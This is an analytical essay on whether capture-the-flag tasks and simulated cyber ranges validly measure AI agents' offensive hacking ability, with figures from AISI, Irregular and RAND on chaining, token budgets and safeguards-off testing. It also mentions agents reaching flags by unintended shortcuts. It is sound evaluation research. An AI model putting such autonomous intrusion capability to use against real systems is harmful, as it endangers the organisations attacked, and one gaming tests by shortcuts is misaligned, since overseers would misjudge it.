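# Can small sandboxed environments measure what AI can do in cyber attack and defence?

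## What these tests are and what it means for one to be valid

Cyber capability evaluations test how well an AI model can attack or defend computer systems. AI companies run them before releasing a model, governments run them to judge the risk to the public, and security firms run them to learn what attackers may soon be able to do. Most measure attack. The models are large language models working as agents. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, gives the model tools such as a command line, keeps a record of its actions, and returns the result of each one until the model finishes or runs out of budget.

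Nearly all of this testing happens in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a model can act without reaching outside systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, publishes free tools for building sandboxes. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three ways isolation can vary: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects its host machine, and how much of the outside network, including the internet, the model can reach. Sandboxes also vary in size, from a single faulty program to an imitation of a whole company.

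### From question sets to real systems

The simplest test is a set of security questions with graded answers. Ghanem (2025) recalled in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that many evaluations looked like this in 2023. The questions test what an AI knows, but there is no machine for it to attack.

The next level up is narrow tasks, which test a single cyber skill in a self-contained setup. The best-known kind is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a puzzle from security competitions. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable server, and whoever returns the string has solved the task. A computer can grade the answer instantly, which helps an evaluator who has a few days with an unreleased model. However, the result is all or nothing, and players post their solutions to public CTFs online, where a model may have read them during training. Cybench, one of several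 collections described in Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, contains 40 tasks from four competitions. The fastest human teams needed between 2 minutes and 25 hours to solve each one.

Other narrow tasks use real software. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which the model must produce an input that triggers a known flaw in an open-source program. ExploitGym has 898 tasks that cover the next step, in which the model receives an input that crashes the program and must turn the crash into control over the machine.

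Narrow tasks share a bare setting. Ghanem described the typical CTF as at best a handful of containers, which are lightweight packages of software that behave like separate machines. Nearly all run Linux. Every container is visible to every other, there are few false trails, and hardly any CTF includes the monitoring a company would use to notice an intruder.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which the attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal. Firewalls separate the machines, the operating systems differ, and a document found in one part of the network may explain how to get into another. MHBench, also in Yan's overview, has 40 such networks of 22 to 50 machines, and its builders modelled ten of them by hand on real incidents, including the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. Many ranges contain a planted attack path, which is a route to the goal that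 the designers built in. AISI's ranges also start after the attacker has gained access to the network, an arrangement known as assumed compromise, so they do not test whether the model could have gained that access itself.

The most realistic tests use real systems, with the owner's permission. AISI tested several models on its own staging platform, a copy of a system where engineers try out changes. One model found a chain of five steps that an ordinary user could follow to reach other users' data, and finding it cost under £150 in model usage. Nobody had planted the weakness, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

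Each level costs more to build than the one below it. Ghanem says good ranges are scarce because the people with the skills to build them are busy defending real networks.

### Small and constrained are separate properties

A test can be criticised because its environment is small or because the attempt is constrained, and these two criticisms are easily confused. Size means how many machines there are and how many steps lie between the start and the goal. The constraints are the time allowed, the tools, internet access, the quality of the scaffold, and the token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean trying to bring out a model's full ability by loosening or improving these constraints.

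The size of a test environment and how tightly the test constrains the model vary independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports runs on a large simulated company network, The Last Ones, with budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens. The models were still making progress when the larger budget ran out, so even that budget constrained them. Tests in small environments can also be tightly constrained. On ExploitGym, where each task concerns a single program, Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved 157 of 898 tasks with a two-hour limit per task and 204 with a six-hour limit. On MHBench, changing the scaffold while keeping the networks the same size raised the number of networks on which Claude Sonnet 4 captured an important asset from 3 of 40 to 37 of 40.

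Tests also differ in their defences, which don't necessarily increase with size either. ExploitGym can run with the standard protections of production software switched on, and Yan reports that Mythos's count dropped to 45 when they were. AISI's ranges through the spring of 2026 were far larger than any ExploitGym task but had no active defender, meaning no person or program that watched for the intrusion and responded to it.

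So if scores rise with the token budget, that is evidence about constraints and doesn't support the claim that the environment should have been bigger.

### Validity belongs to the conclusion

A test is valid to the degree that its score supports the conclusion people draw from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the standard treatment for AI benchmarks, uses the psychologists' term "construct validity" for cases where the thing being measured, such as intelligence or reasoning, is too abstract to observe directly. "Hacking ability" is also a construct. With 29 expert reviewers, Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was said to measure, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in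 ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures show that standards were low for language-model benchmarks in general, but the sample ends in 2024 and doesn't give a failure rate for cyber tests in particular.

People commonly speak of a valid or an invalid test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adopt a stricter usage from educational measurement, in which validity is a feature of how someone interprets or uses a score. They put it as a short formula:

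M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) stands for the scores measured on a set of models F, I for the inference someone wants to draw from them, and A for the assumptions that inference needs. Stronger inferences need more assumptions. Concluding that a model would do about as well on further tasks of the same sort requires assuming only that the tasks did not leak into its training, that the evaluator sampled them fairly, and that there were enough of them. Concluding that the model could take over a bank's network also requires assuming that the bank's machines resemble the test machines, that its defenders would not notice, and that skill at single steps carries over to long sequences.

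Whether Cybench is valid therefore depends on what its scores are used to show. The same score can be good evidence that a model can exploit certain flaws on an unprotected server but poor evidence that it could cross a monitored corporate network undetected.

For cyber tests, three questions about a score do most of the work.

A test has what Bean and colleagues call content validity if it contains the skills that matter. Real intruders have to explore, abandon dead ends and avoid detection. Ghanem said avoiding detection is probably the first ability he would want to check, but a CTF without monitoring doesn't test it.

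Predictive validity is how well a test's score predicts performance elsewhere. A test can have predictive validity without content validity, and vice versa. A short puzzle might rank models in the same order as a week-long intrusion would, even though it tests few of the skills the intrusion requires, just as a vocabulary test can predict school marks in subjects it doesn't cover. A single elaborate range may test every relevant skill and still predict badly, because a model's result depends on the quirks of that one network.

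**Can it tell strong models apart?** A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. ExploitBench, a set of 41 bugs in the JavaScript engine of Google's browser, saturated quickly. In the round that Yan describes, no publicly available model managed to run its own code, while the restricted Mythos Preview did so on 18 bugs. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 100%. The company worried that the older bugs had contaminated the result, so it assembled 20 more recent ones, and Astra again came out far ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer set separates the models even though its environment is no larger or more realistic than the old one.

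### Floors and ceilings

Success and failure on a test provide very different amounts of information. When Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI concluded that it was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access. This is a lower bound on the model's ability. If the success was genuine, the model can complete the test with that scaffold and budget. Evaluators have to check that it was genuine, since an agent may reach a flag by a shortcut the designers never intended. ExploitGym used two other models to read the transcripts and confirm that the agent had attacked the intended flaw.

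A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, but it may also have run out of tokens, had a clumsy scaffold, refused part of the task, or become stuck on something the evaluator wasn't trying to measure. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a second AISI range built around industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network in front of that equipment. AISI noted that the result therefore didn't show that the model was bad at industrial attacks. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the model (a version saved later in the same line of training) had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that a failure may be a fair guide to a model's ability for only a short time, though it doesn't prove that the April version could have completed the range with more time.

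Chance adds to the problem, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in five will still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Ten attempts is a common number because ranges are expensive to run. Yet a one-in-five success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry for the price of some tokens.

A success in a test shows the least a model can do, but only in that test's setting. Concluding that a model could take over a hospital's network because it took over a test network assumes that the hospital's is no harder to attack. AISI declined to make that assumption about Mythos Preview, and wrote that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. So although the points above seem to suggest that tests understate what models can do in real situations, even a genuine success can overstate what a model would do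 against a guarded target.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Companies train their public models to refuse requests for help with crime, and add filters that block some of what gets through. Evaluators often remove these safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what a model can do, including whether criminals could misuse it. In results published in December 2026, two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, the institute's most difficult range so far, with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the models might perform differently with the safeguards on, as they are in the public product.

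Such a test measures what the model could do for someone who had got round the safeguards, or whom the developer trusted with an unrestricted version. Measuring what an ordinary customer can get out of the product requires a test of the product. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, tested the publicly available coding agent Claude Code. The researchers gave it CTFs that people had mostly failed in an earlier experiment, even with a 2025 chatbot to help them. It solved each one in under an hour, from prompts that contained no real security knowledge, for less than $20 altogether.

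Confusing the two questions leads to mistakes. A refusal by the public product isn't evidence that the model is unable to do the task, and a success with the safeguards off isn't evidence that a criminal could have got the same help. ExploitGym ran under special access programmes that lifted the companies' filters, but some models still refused some tasks because of their training, so their scores reflect both inability and refusal.

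### The argument that small environments understate

By the middle of 2026, many people who build or use these tests had become dissatisfied with the small ones. David Slater co-founded Armadin, whose AI agents do red teaming, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. "We're testing maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities," he says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Armadin's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and by the end of 2025 the company regarded those benchmarks as "totally saturated". Armadin sells red teaming, so it benefits from the view that static tests are not enough, but others without that interest agree with much of it. Sperisen and colleagues think CTFs may be close to saturation and want environments with active defenders, though they concede that these cost much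 more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of ranges, argues that isolated CTFs and single bugs cannot settle whether AI systems can carry out realistic attacks.

Pieced together from statements like these, the argument runs:

1. Real intrusions require things that small environments leave out, such as long chains of steps, exploration and the avoidance of defenders.
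2. Limits placed on tests lower the scores, and easy tests hide the differences between strong models.
3. So small environments understate what AI can do.
4. Larger and more realistic ranges correct the error.
5. So red teams and defenders need such ranges.

The step from (1) to (3) is the weak point, because knowing that a test omits something doesn't tell us whether its results are too high or too low. Leaving out a real company's forgotten accounts, neglected machines and other ways in may make a capable model look weaker than it is, but leaving out the alarms, false trails and on-call staff makes the attack easier. *CyScenarioBench*, from the testing lab Irregular, states that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk" because models often do well on individual tasks and then fail when they have to string them together. On its face, that is a reason to think single-task tests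 *overstate* the risk. Irregular may mean that such tests miss an entire kind of risk, that of a model guiding a novice through a complete attack, which would be a fair complaint about content but a different claim from (3).

Premise (2) combines a claim about tight budgets with one about saturation, and the saturation claim gives (3) more support. Tight budgets do lower scores, but they do so on cyber ranges as well as on puzzles, and a bigger budget fixes the problem. Saturation is a stronger objection because two models with full marks may differ greatly in ability, though harder small tasks might be enough to tell them apart.

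Reynolds (2026) also points out, in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, that a series of inferences like this one can fail even when each is well supported, because one study's conclusion may not match the next one's starting point. For example, "realistic" in (4) might describe a simulated firm of thirty machines, while the defender in (5) runs a hospital with several thousand, and the shared word makes this mismatch easy to miss.

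The main objection to the argument is that small environments make attacks easier. AISI says that even the larger ranges it used for Mythos Preview were easier targets than real networks, because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. A CTF on a flat network is easier still. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from SpecterOps, a security firm that builds very large ranges for AI testing and wants to sell them, says that condensed scenarios favour the strengths of AI, and that real networks demand long-term reasoning with which current models struggle. This argument supports (4) and (5), but it depends on (3) being false. A single result can also contain both kinds of error. When a model attempts a CTF with a small token budget and no defender, the budget lowers its score and the lack of a defender raises it, and we can't tell from the score alone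 which effect was larger.

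## Do single tasks predict complete attacks?

Nobody in this debate disputes premise (1), that real intrusions require things small environments leave out. The most direct evidence on whether leaving them out raises or lowers scores comes from testing the same models on single tasks and on complete attacks.

### What a complete attack adds

A narrow task gives the model its target, whereas in a complete intrusion the model has to choose its targets, and each success has to enable the next step. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assembles cyber ranges out of single vulnerabilities, each of which an AI agent had already exploited separately. When the system combined them at random, the agent could complete an attack from end to end on only 4% of the networks. The figure rose to 43.5% when the system matched what each step yields to what the next one needs.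 For instance, a flaw that lets an intruder read files is no help if the next step depends on running commands. The figure reached 60% when the system also checked the conditions that each exploit had needed when the agent first carried it out, such as particular tools.

An intruder also has to keep track of which machines it controls, which passwords it has found, and where each password works, often over hundreds of actions. Some of what it tries will fail, and it has to notice and choose another route. Most of the machines and documents it comes across in a company will have nothing to do with its goal.

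AISI made a similar case in February 2025, when Ghanem explained why the institute was moving from CTFs to ranges. He objected to the bare settings described above and to all-or-nothing scoring, which led AISI to add checkpoints or have graders read the transcripts to see how far each agent got. Capturing a flag also shows only that the agent found some information, whereas a real attacker may need to smuggle data out or control a physical machine. Puzzle designers leave out long searches because human players would find them tedious, but Ghanem expected those searches to be among the most informative tasks for comparing models with people.

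Ghanem conceded that one could fix any of these defects in a CTF, but AISI built ranges from scratch because so many needed fixing at once. His reasons did not include CTF scores being too low.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Models at first did poorly on AISI's ranges. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best models completed half of the apprentice-level narrow tasks and had begun to solve expert ones, but that they "still struggle" with realistic multi-stage challenges. The evidence came from a range with nine flags, of which AISI charted the first three. Models got the easiest one increasingly often but seldom got the other two. The chart scores each flag in isolation, so errors carried over from one flag to the next can't explain the low scores, and those two flags may simply have been hard.

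The Last Ones is a better test of chaining. It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines split into four sections, called subnets. The model starts inside the network with no passwords and has to take 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower, the industrial range, has 7 steps, but models took longer to solve it, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

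In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10. It also reported that the newer Mythos checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. By the summer the best models were completing 28.5 steps of The Last Ones on average, and one had finished it in 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished in 1 of 10.

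The increase from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts is weak evidence by itself that the newer Mythos checkpoint is better. A standard 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, so the two intervals overlap for most of their length. If both checkpoints had the same 45% chance of finishing, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably better, though, since it also solved a range that the older one could not.

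The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure, because a run that fails at step 25 counts for more than one that fails at step 5. But it is less steady than 32 separate measurements would be, because a model that gets stuck at step 11 never reaches the 21 steps after it, which it might have found easy.

### Do the two kinds of test rank models alike?

AISI also runs a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four difficulty tiers. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists the scores on the expert tier, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives GPT-5.5's average on The Last Ones. The table shows these scores alongside the range results from spring 2026.

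| Model | Expert narrow tasks | Average steps on The Last Ones | Complete solves | 95% interval for solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | about 22 | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 68.6% | 22 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 16 or fewer | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

The rankings agree about as well as they could with so little data. Both put GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.4. They disagree about which of the top two is better, but neither test is precise enough to show that. The gap between the two on the narrow tasks is within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview's score has changed by more than that gap since AISI's April report, which gave it 73%.

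Narrow tasks are a worse guide to performance on cyber ranges for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On the range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the range. In both cases, the narrow tasks made the open model look stronger than it was on the range. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also says a stall might reflect either a lack of cyber skill at that step or an inability to sustain a long plan.

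Irregular found a similar split. Its CyScenarioBench has three levels: single tasks, paths of several steps, and whole campaigns with more than one possible route. To write a scenario, Irregular takes a real incident, works out which decisions the attacker made and what each depended on, and builds a new environment around those decisions. The scenarios include security monitoring, simulated employees whom the model may try to deceive, and sometimes recordings of meetings. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

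Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reported that GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 80% on single tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 79% on those in simulated network attacks, but solved none of the scenarios. Irregular called this the "composition gap" and said a different scaffold might have narrowed it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91% and 98% on the same two kinds of task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once but averaged 28% across attempts. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular judged GLM-5.2 comparable in technical depth to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on bounded tasks, although it solved no scenarios and the other three models all did better on that suite.

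Chaining tasks together explains only part of these gaps. The scenarios also require skills that most of the single tasks don't, including deceiving people and staying unnoticed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56% on single tasks in evading detection. If an operation needed one task of each of Irregular's three kinds, and success on each were independent, its chance of success would be 0.98 × 0.91 × 0.56, or about 50%. Much of that shortfall comes from weakness at evasion, which was already visible in the single-task scores.

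### The arithmetic of chaining

A simple model shows how much chaining could matter. Suppose an attack has N steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is then

P = p^N

If an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and a model has a 95% chance of completing each one, then P, its chance of completing the whole attack, is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so it would fail about four out of five attempts.

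If the model can retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, a step fails only when both tries fail. This happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so P is 0.9975^32, or about 92%. If the retry works only three times in ten, because the model tends to repeat its mistake, the chance of success per step is 96.5% and the chance of completing the attack is about 32%. The same score on single tasks is therefore compatible with a 19%, 32% or 92% chance of completing the attack, depending on how well the model recovers from failed steps.

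*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the formula only as a baseline. It also sketches a slightly richer model, in which an agent's survival over a long run depends mainly on how often it detects an error and recovers.

The best data on how well real agents recover from mistakes come from outside cyber security. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After its first mistake, an agent still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. A wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Agents repairing software often failed to see their errors but recovered anyway because the environment caught the errors, while agents operating a computer tended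 to notice that something was wrong but stay stuck. Feedback in hacking is probably mixed. A failed exploit is usually obvious, but a false belief about a network's structure may produce no error message.

Long tasks can go worse than the formula predicts when one error leads to others. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B, a small model, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it should have succeeded on about 33.0% of tasks roughly four times as long, but it succeeded on 22.2%. Three stronger models in the same study still succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks.

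*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a version of the formula that uses time instead of steps. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute a human would need, every model has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its success rate halves again each time the task gets longer by that amount. AISI's results then suggest that The Last Ones is harder than its length implies. A model that finishes a 20-hour attack 60% of the time should finish 8-hour tasks about 82% of the time. AISI's narrow suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, with a far smaller token budget than it had on the range. We would expect this if chaining adds a difficulty of its own. But six tasks are very few, and the true solve rate on the range could easily be 80%,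 which would make the discrepancy small.

### Measuring the chain one machine at a time

A cleaner comparison would vary only the length of the chain. Jiang and colleagues came close with RangeBench, a set of 1,148 automatically built ranges. Each range has three vulnerable machines in a row, each with a hidden objective, so a single run shows which machines the agent took. The agents knew which services were vulnerable and to which publicly known flaw, so taking the first machine was much like an ordinary narrow task.

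The last column below is the cube of the success rate on the first machine. The simple formula predicts this value for three independent machines of equal difficulty.

| Model | First machine | All three machines | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 9% |

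The success rate on the first machine overstates the success rate on the whole chain. Of the runs that took the first machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed later, depending on the model. But every model in these runs did much better than the formula predicts, whereas Qwen3 30B did worse. Once Kimi K3 had taken the first machine, it took each further one about 87% of the time.

The most likely explanation is that the model refused or gave up at once in some runs. Jiang and colleagues counted these runs as failures, and they ended on the first machine, so the runs that got past it were those in which the model was working properly. Each run also had a one-hour limit, and Kimi K3's median run took 44.6 minutes, so some attacks probably failed on the later machines because time ran out. Chaining tasks may therefore reduce success less than the table suggests.

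The four models rank in the same order on the first machine as on all three, which mildly supports using single tasks to rank models. The support is only mild because both columns come from the same runs, and a model that does badly on the first machine has fewer chances to reach the third.

RangeBench also separates the difficulty of chaining from that of searching, and searching matters more. When the agents received a map of the network but no information about the flaws, Kimi K3's success on the full chain fell from 55.7% to 20.1%. With only an entry address and a goal, it fell to 15.4%. Part of the drop may be due to memory, since naming a published flaw can cue what a model learned about it in training. Irrelevant machines reduced success less and mostly added work. Enlarging the network from about 7 visible machines to about 50 cut Kimi K3's success from 60.8% to 50.2%, while the median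 number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177.

*AgentCyberRange* supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 31.7% of the tasks that begin inside a network, and 46.3% when it received more specific hints. On tasks that required it to find flaws in real web applications, hints doubled its score from 16.1% to 33.0%. A typical narrow task already gives this kind of help, because it directs the model to something the designers made vulnerable. The most important thing that small tests leave out may be the need to find the target, although premise (1) is usually stated as a claim about long chains.

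RangeBench is also limited because all its chains are linear sequences of known flaws. Ghanem had also warned that ranges generated from interchangeable parts lose the clues that a human designer would plant in one part of the network about another. Such clues might make an attack easier or harder.

### Two firms, opposite claims

In all these comparisons, models do worse on complete attacks than on the individual steps. This supports SpecterOps's claim that condensed scenarios make AI models look more capable than they are, although its sales page gives no figures. Its remark that current models struggle is quickly becoming outdated, since some now finish The Last Ones in more than half of their attempts.

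The results fit less well with Irregular's claim that tests of single tasks underestimate operational risk. In its reports on individual models, Irregular tends to treat the gap between performance on single tasks and on complete attacks as a limit on what a model can do alone. After GPT-5.2-Codex failed every scenario, Irregular concluded that the main risk came from the model's help with separate tasks rather than from autonomous attacks.

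Like SpecterOps, Irregular sells this kind of testing, and its paper *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* promotes its suite of scenarios and names OpenAI and Anthropic as partners that use its tests. The two firms' claims conflict, but both favour buying such tests. AISI's evidence is not fully independent of the firms either, since SpecterOps helped to design and build AISI's ranges and Irregular helped to build its advanced narrow tasks. But AISI ran the models itself, and Jiang and colleagues, who work at Chinese universities and Huawei, found the same pattern.

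Irregular's claim is defensible if it concerns the speed of change. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench. A few months later the first closed models were solving scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a model that completed some of them but still lost track of the task over long sequences, and GPT-5.6 Sol later solved 7 of 11. The score on single tasks in simulated network attacks rose from 79% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 98% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who watched only the single-task score would have seen a moderate improvement on an already good result and missed the point at which complete attacks became possible.

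The simple formula accounts for much of this. Over ten independent steps with no retries, a model with a 79% chance of success at each step has a 9% chance of completing the attack, while a model with a 98% chance at each step has an 82% chance. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues more generally that once accuracy per step is high, small gains greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Better recovery from failure also raises the chance of completing an attack. Irregular credits Kimi K3's first solved scenario partly to keeping track of the attack and recovering from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2 did. Single-task results can therefore overstate a model's current chance of completing an attack while understating how fast that chance is growing.

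Single-task tests are also too imprecise to forecast complete attacks. If an attack requires 32 independent steps, a model with a 98% chance of success at each step completes it 52% of the time, while one with a 99.5% chance completes it 85% of the time. Irregular's suite has 22 single tasks of medium or high difficulty, far too few to tell those two models apart.

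## How budgets, tools and easy tests hide ability

Premise (2) is that limits placed on tests lower scores and easy tests hide the differences between strong models. Both claims hold up well. The best measurements of the first come from AISI, which deliberately sets a tight token budget in one of its main tests and has since measured how much ability that budget hides.

### AISI's time horizons

AISI tracks progress with the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. That figure applies only to tasks like those in the suite,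 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

To describe the pace of progress, AISI fits a curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months, so horizons would grow 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster curve, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

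AISI has little data on the longest tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for the six that take eight hours or more. The curve also covers only a few models, although leaving out any one of them only moves the pre-Mythos estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A bigger problem is that the best models hardly ever fail the long tasks. Mythos Preview has a perfect record on those six, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time under the cap and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Finding the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80% requires some failures, so the upper limits of these models' horizons are very uncertain.

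Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, and accepts this to keep horizons measurable and comparable between models. On its ranges, AISI allows 100 million tokens, forty times the cap, and scores were still rising at that limit.

But an equal cap makes for a fair comparison only if it holds every model back about equally.

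### Raising the cap

Small token budgets made sense for older models, which lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failed approach, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study with Irregular, found that this began to change with the frontier models of November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in the field. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

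Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

S(B) = a + b × log₂(B)

B is the token budget, while a and b depend on the model and the tasks. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so b, the gain per doubling, would be about 5.4 points. Gaining another 5.4 points would take 50 million more tokens per attempt. Small budgets therefore hide much of a model's ability, but the formula doesn't show what budget would be large enough.

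Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This starts high because few low-budget attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, but it doesn't show the most a model can do, and an attacker who badly wants one target may pay far more. At 50 million tokens, an average run cost AISI about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

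McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give the most systematic evidence. They analysed ten models on 71 of AISI's narrow tasks and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, they set a low bar, counting any gain of just over 0.3 percentage points between half the budget and the full budget as improvement. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5 had stalled at a low level, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had levelled off after completing most of the steps. AISI's paper on its ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, had reported no plateau across seven models released up to February 2026.

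More tokens don't help on every task. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from the usual 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. In hacking it often can, by trying an exploit and seeing whether it works.

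In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that newer models gain more from a bigger token budget than older ones do. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The cap therefore affects estimates of how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The Decoder's report on these findings gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Both are shorter than 4.7 months, probably because they cover only the most recent models.

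The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact figures. A horizon of 14 hours is longer than the longest task in the suite as of May, so the figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. The 2-hour figure also looks oddly low, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had succeeded in nearly every attempt at tasks of eight hours or more under the same cap. This is probably because strong models still fail some shorter tasks, which lowers the fitted curve. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

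The token cap does little harm for some purposes, such as comparing models. AISI gave open-weight and closed models 2.5 million tokens each on 70 of its tasks, then matched the open-weight models to the closed models with the most similar scores. The matches were the same when it repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens on the full suite of 96 tasks. Readers can therefore use the capped scores to estimate how many months GLM-5.2 is behind the frontier, but the scores are less reliable for judging whether it can do a particular task, because a failure may only mean that it ran out of tokens.

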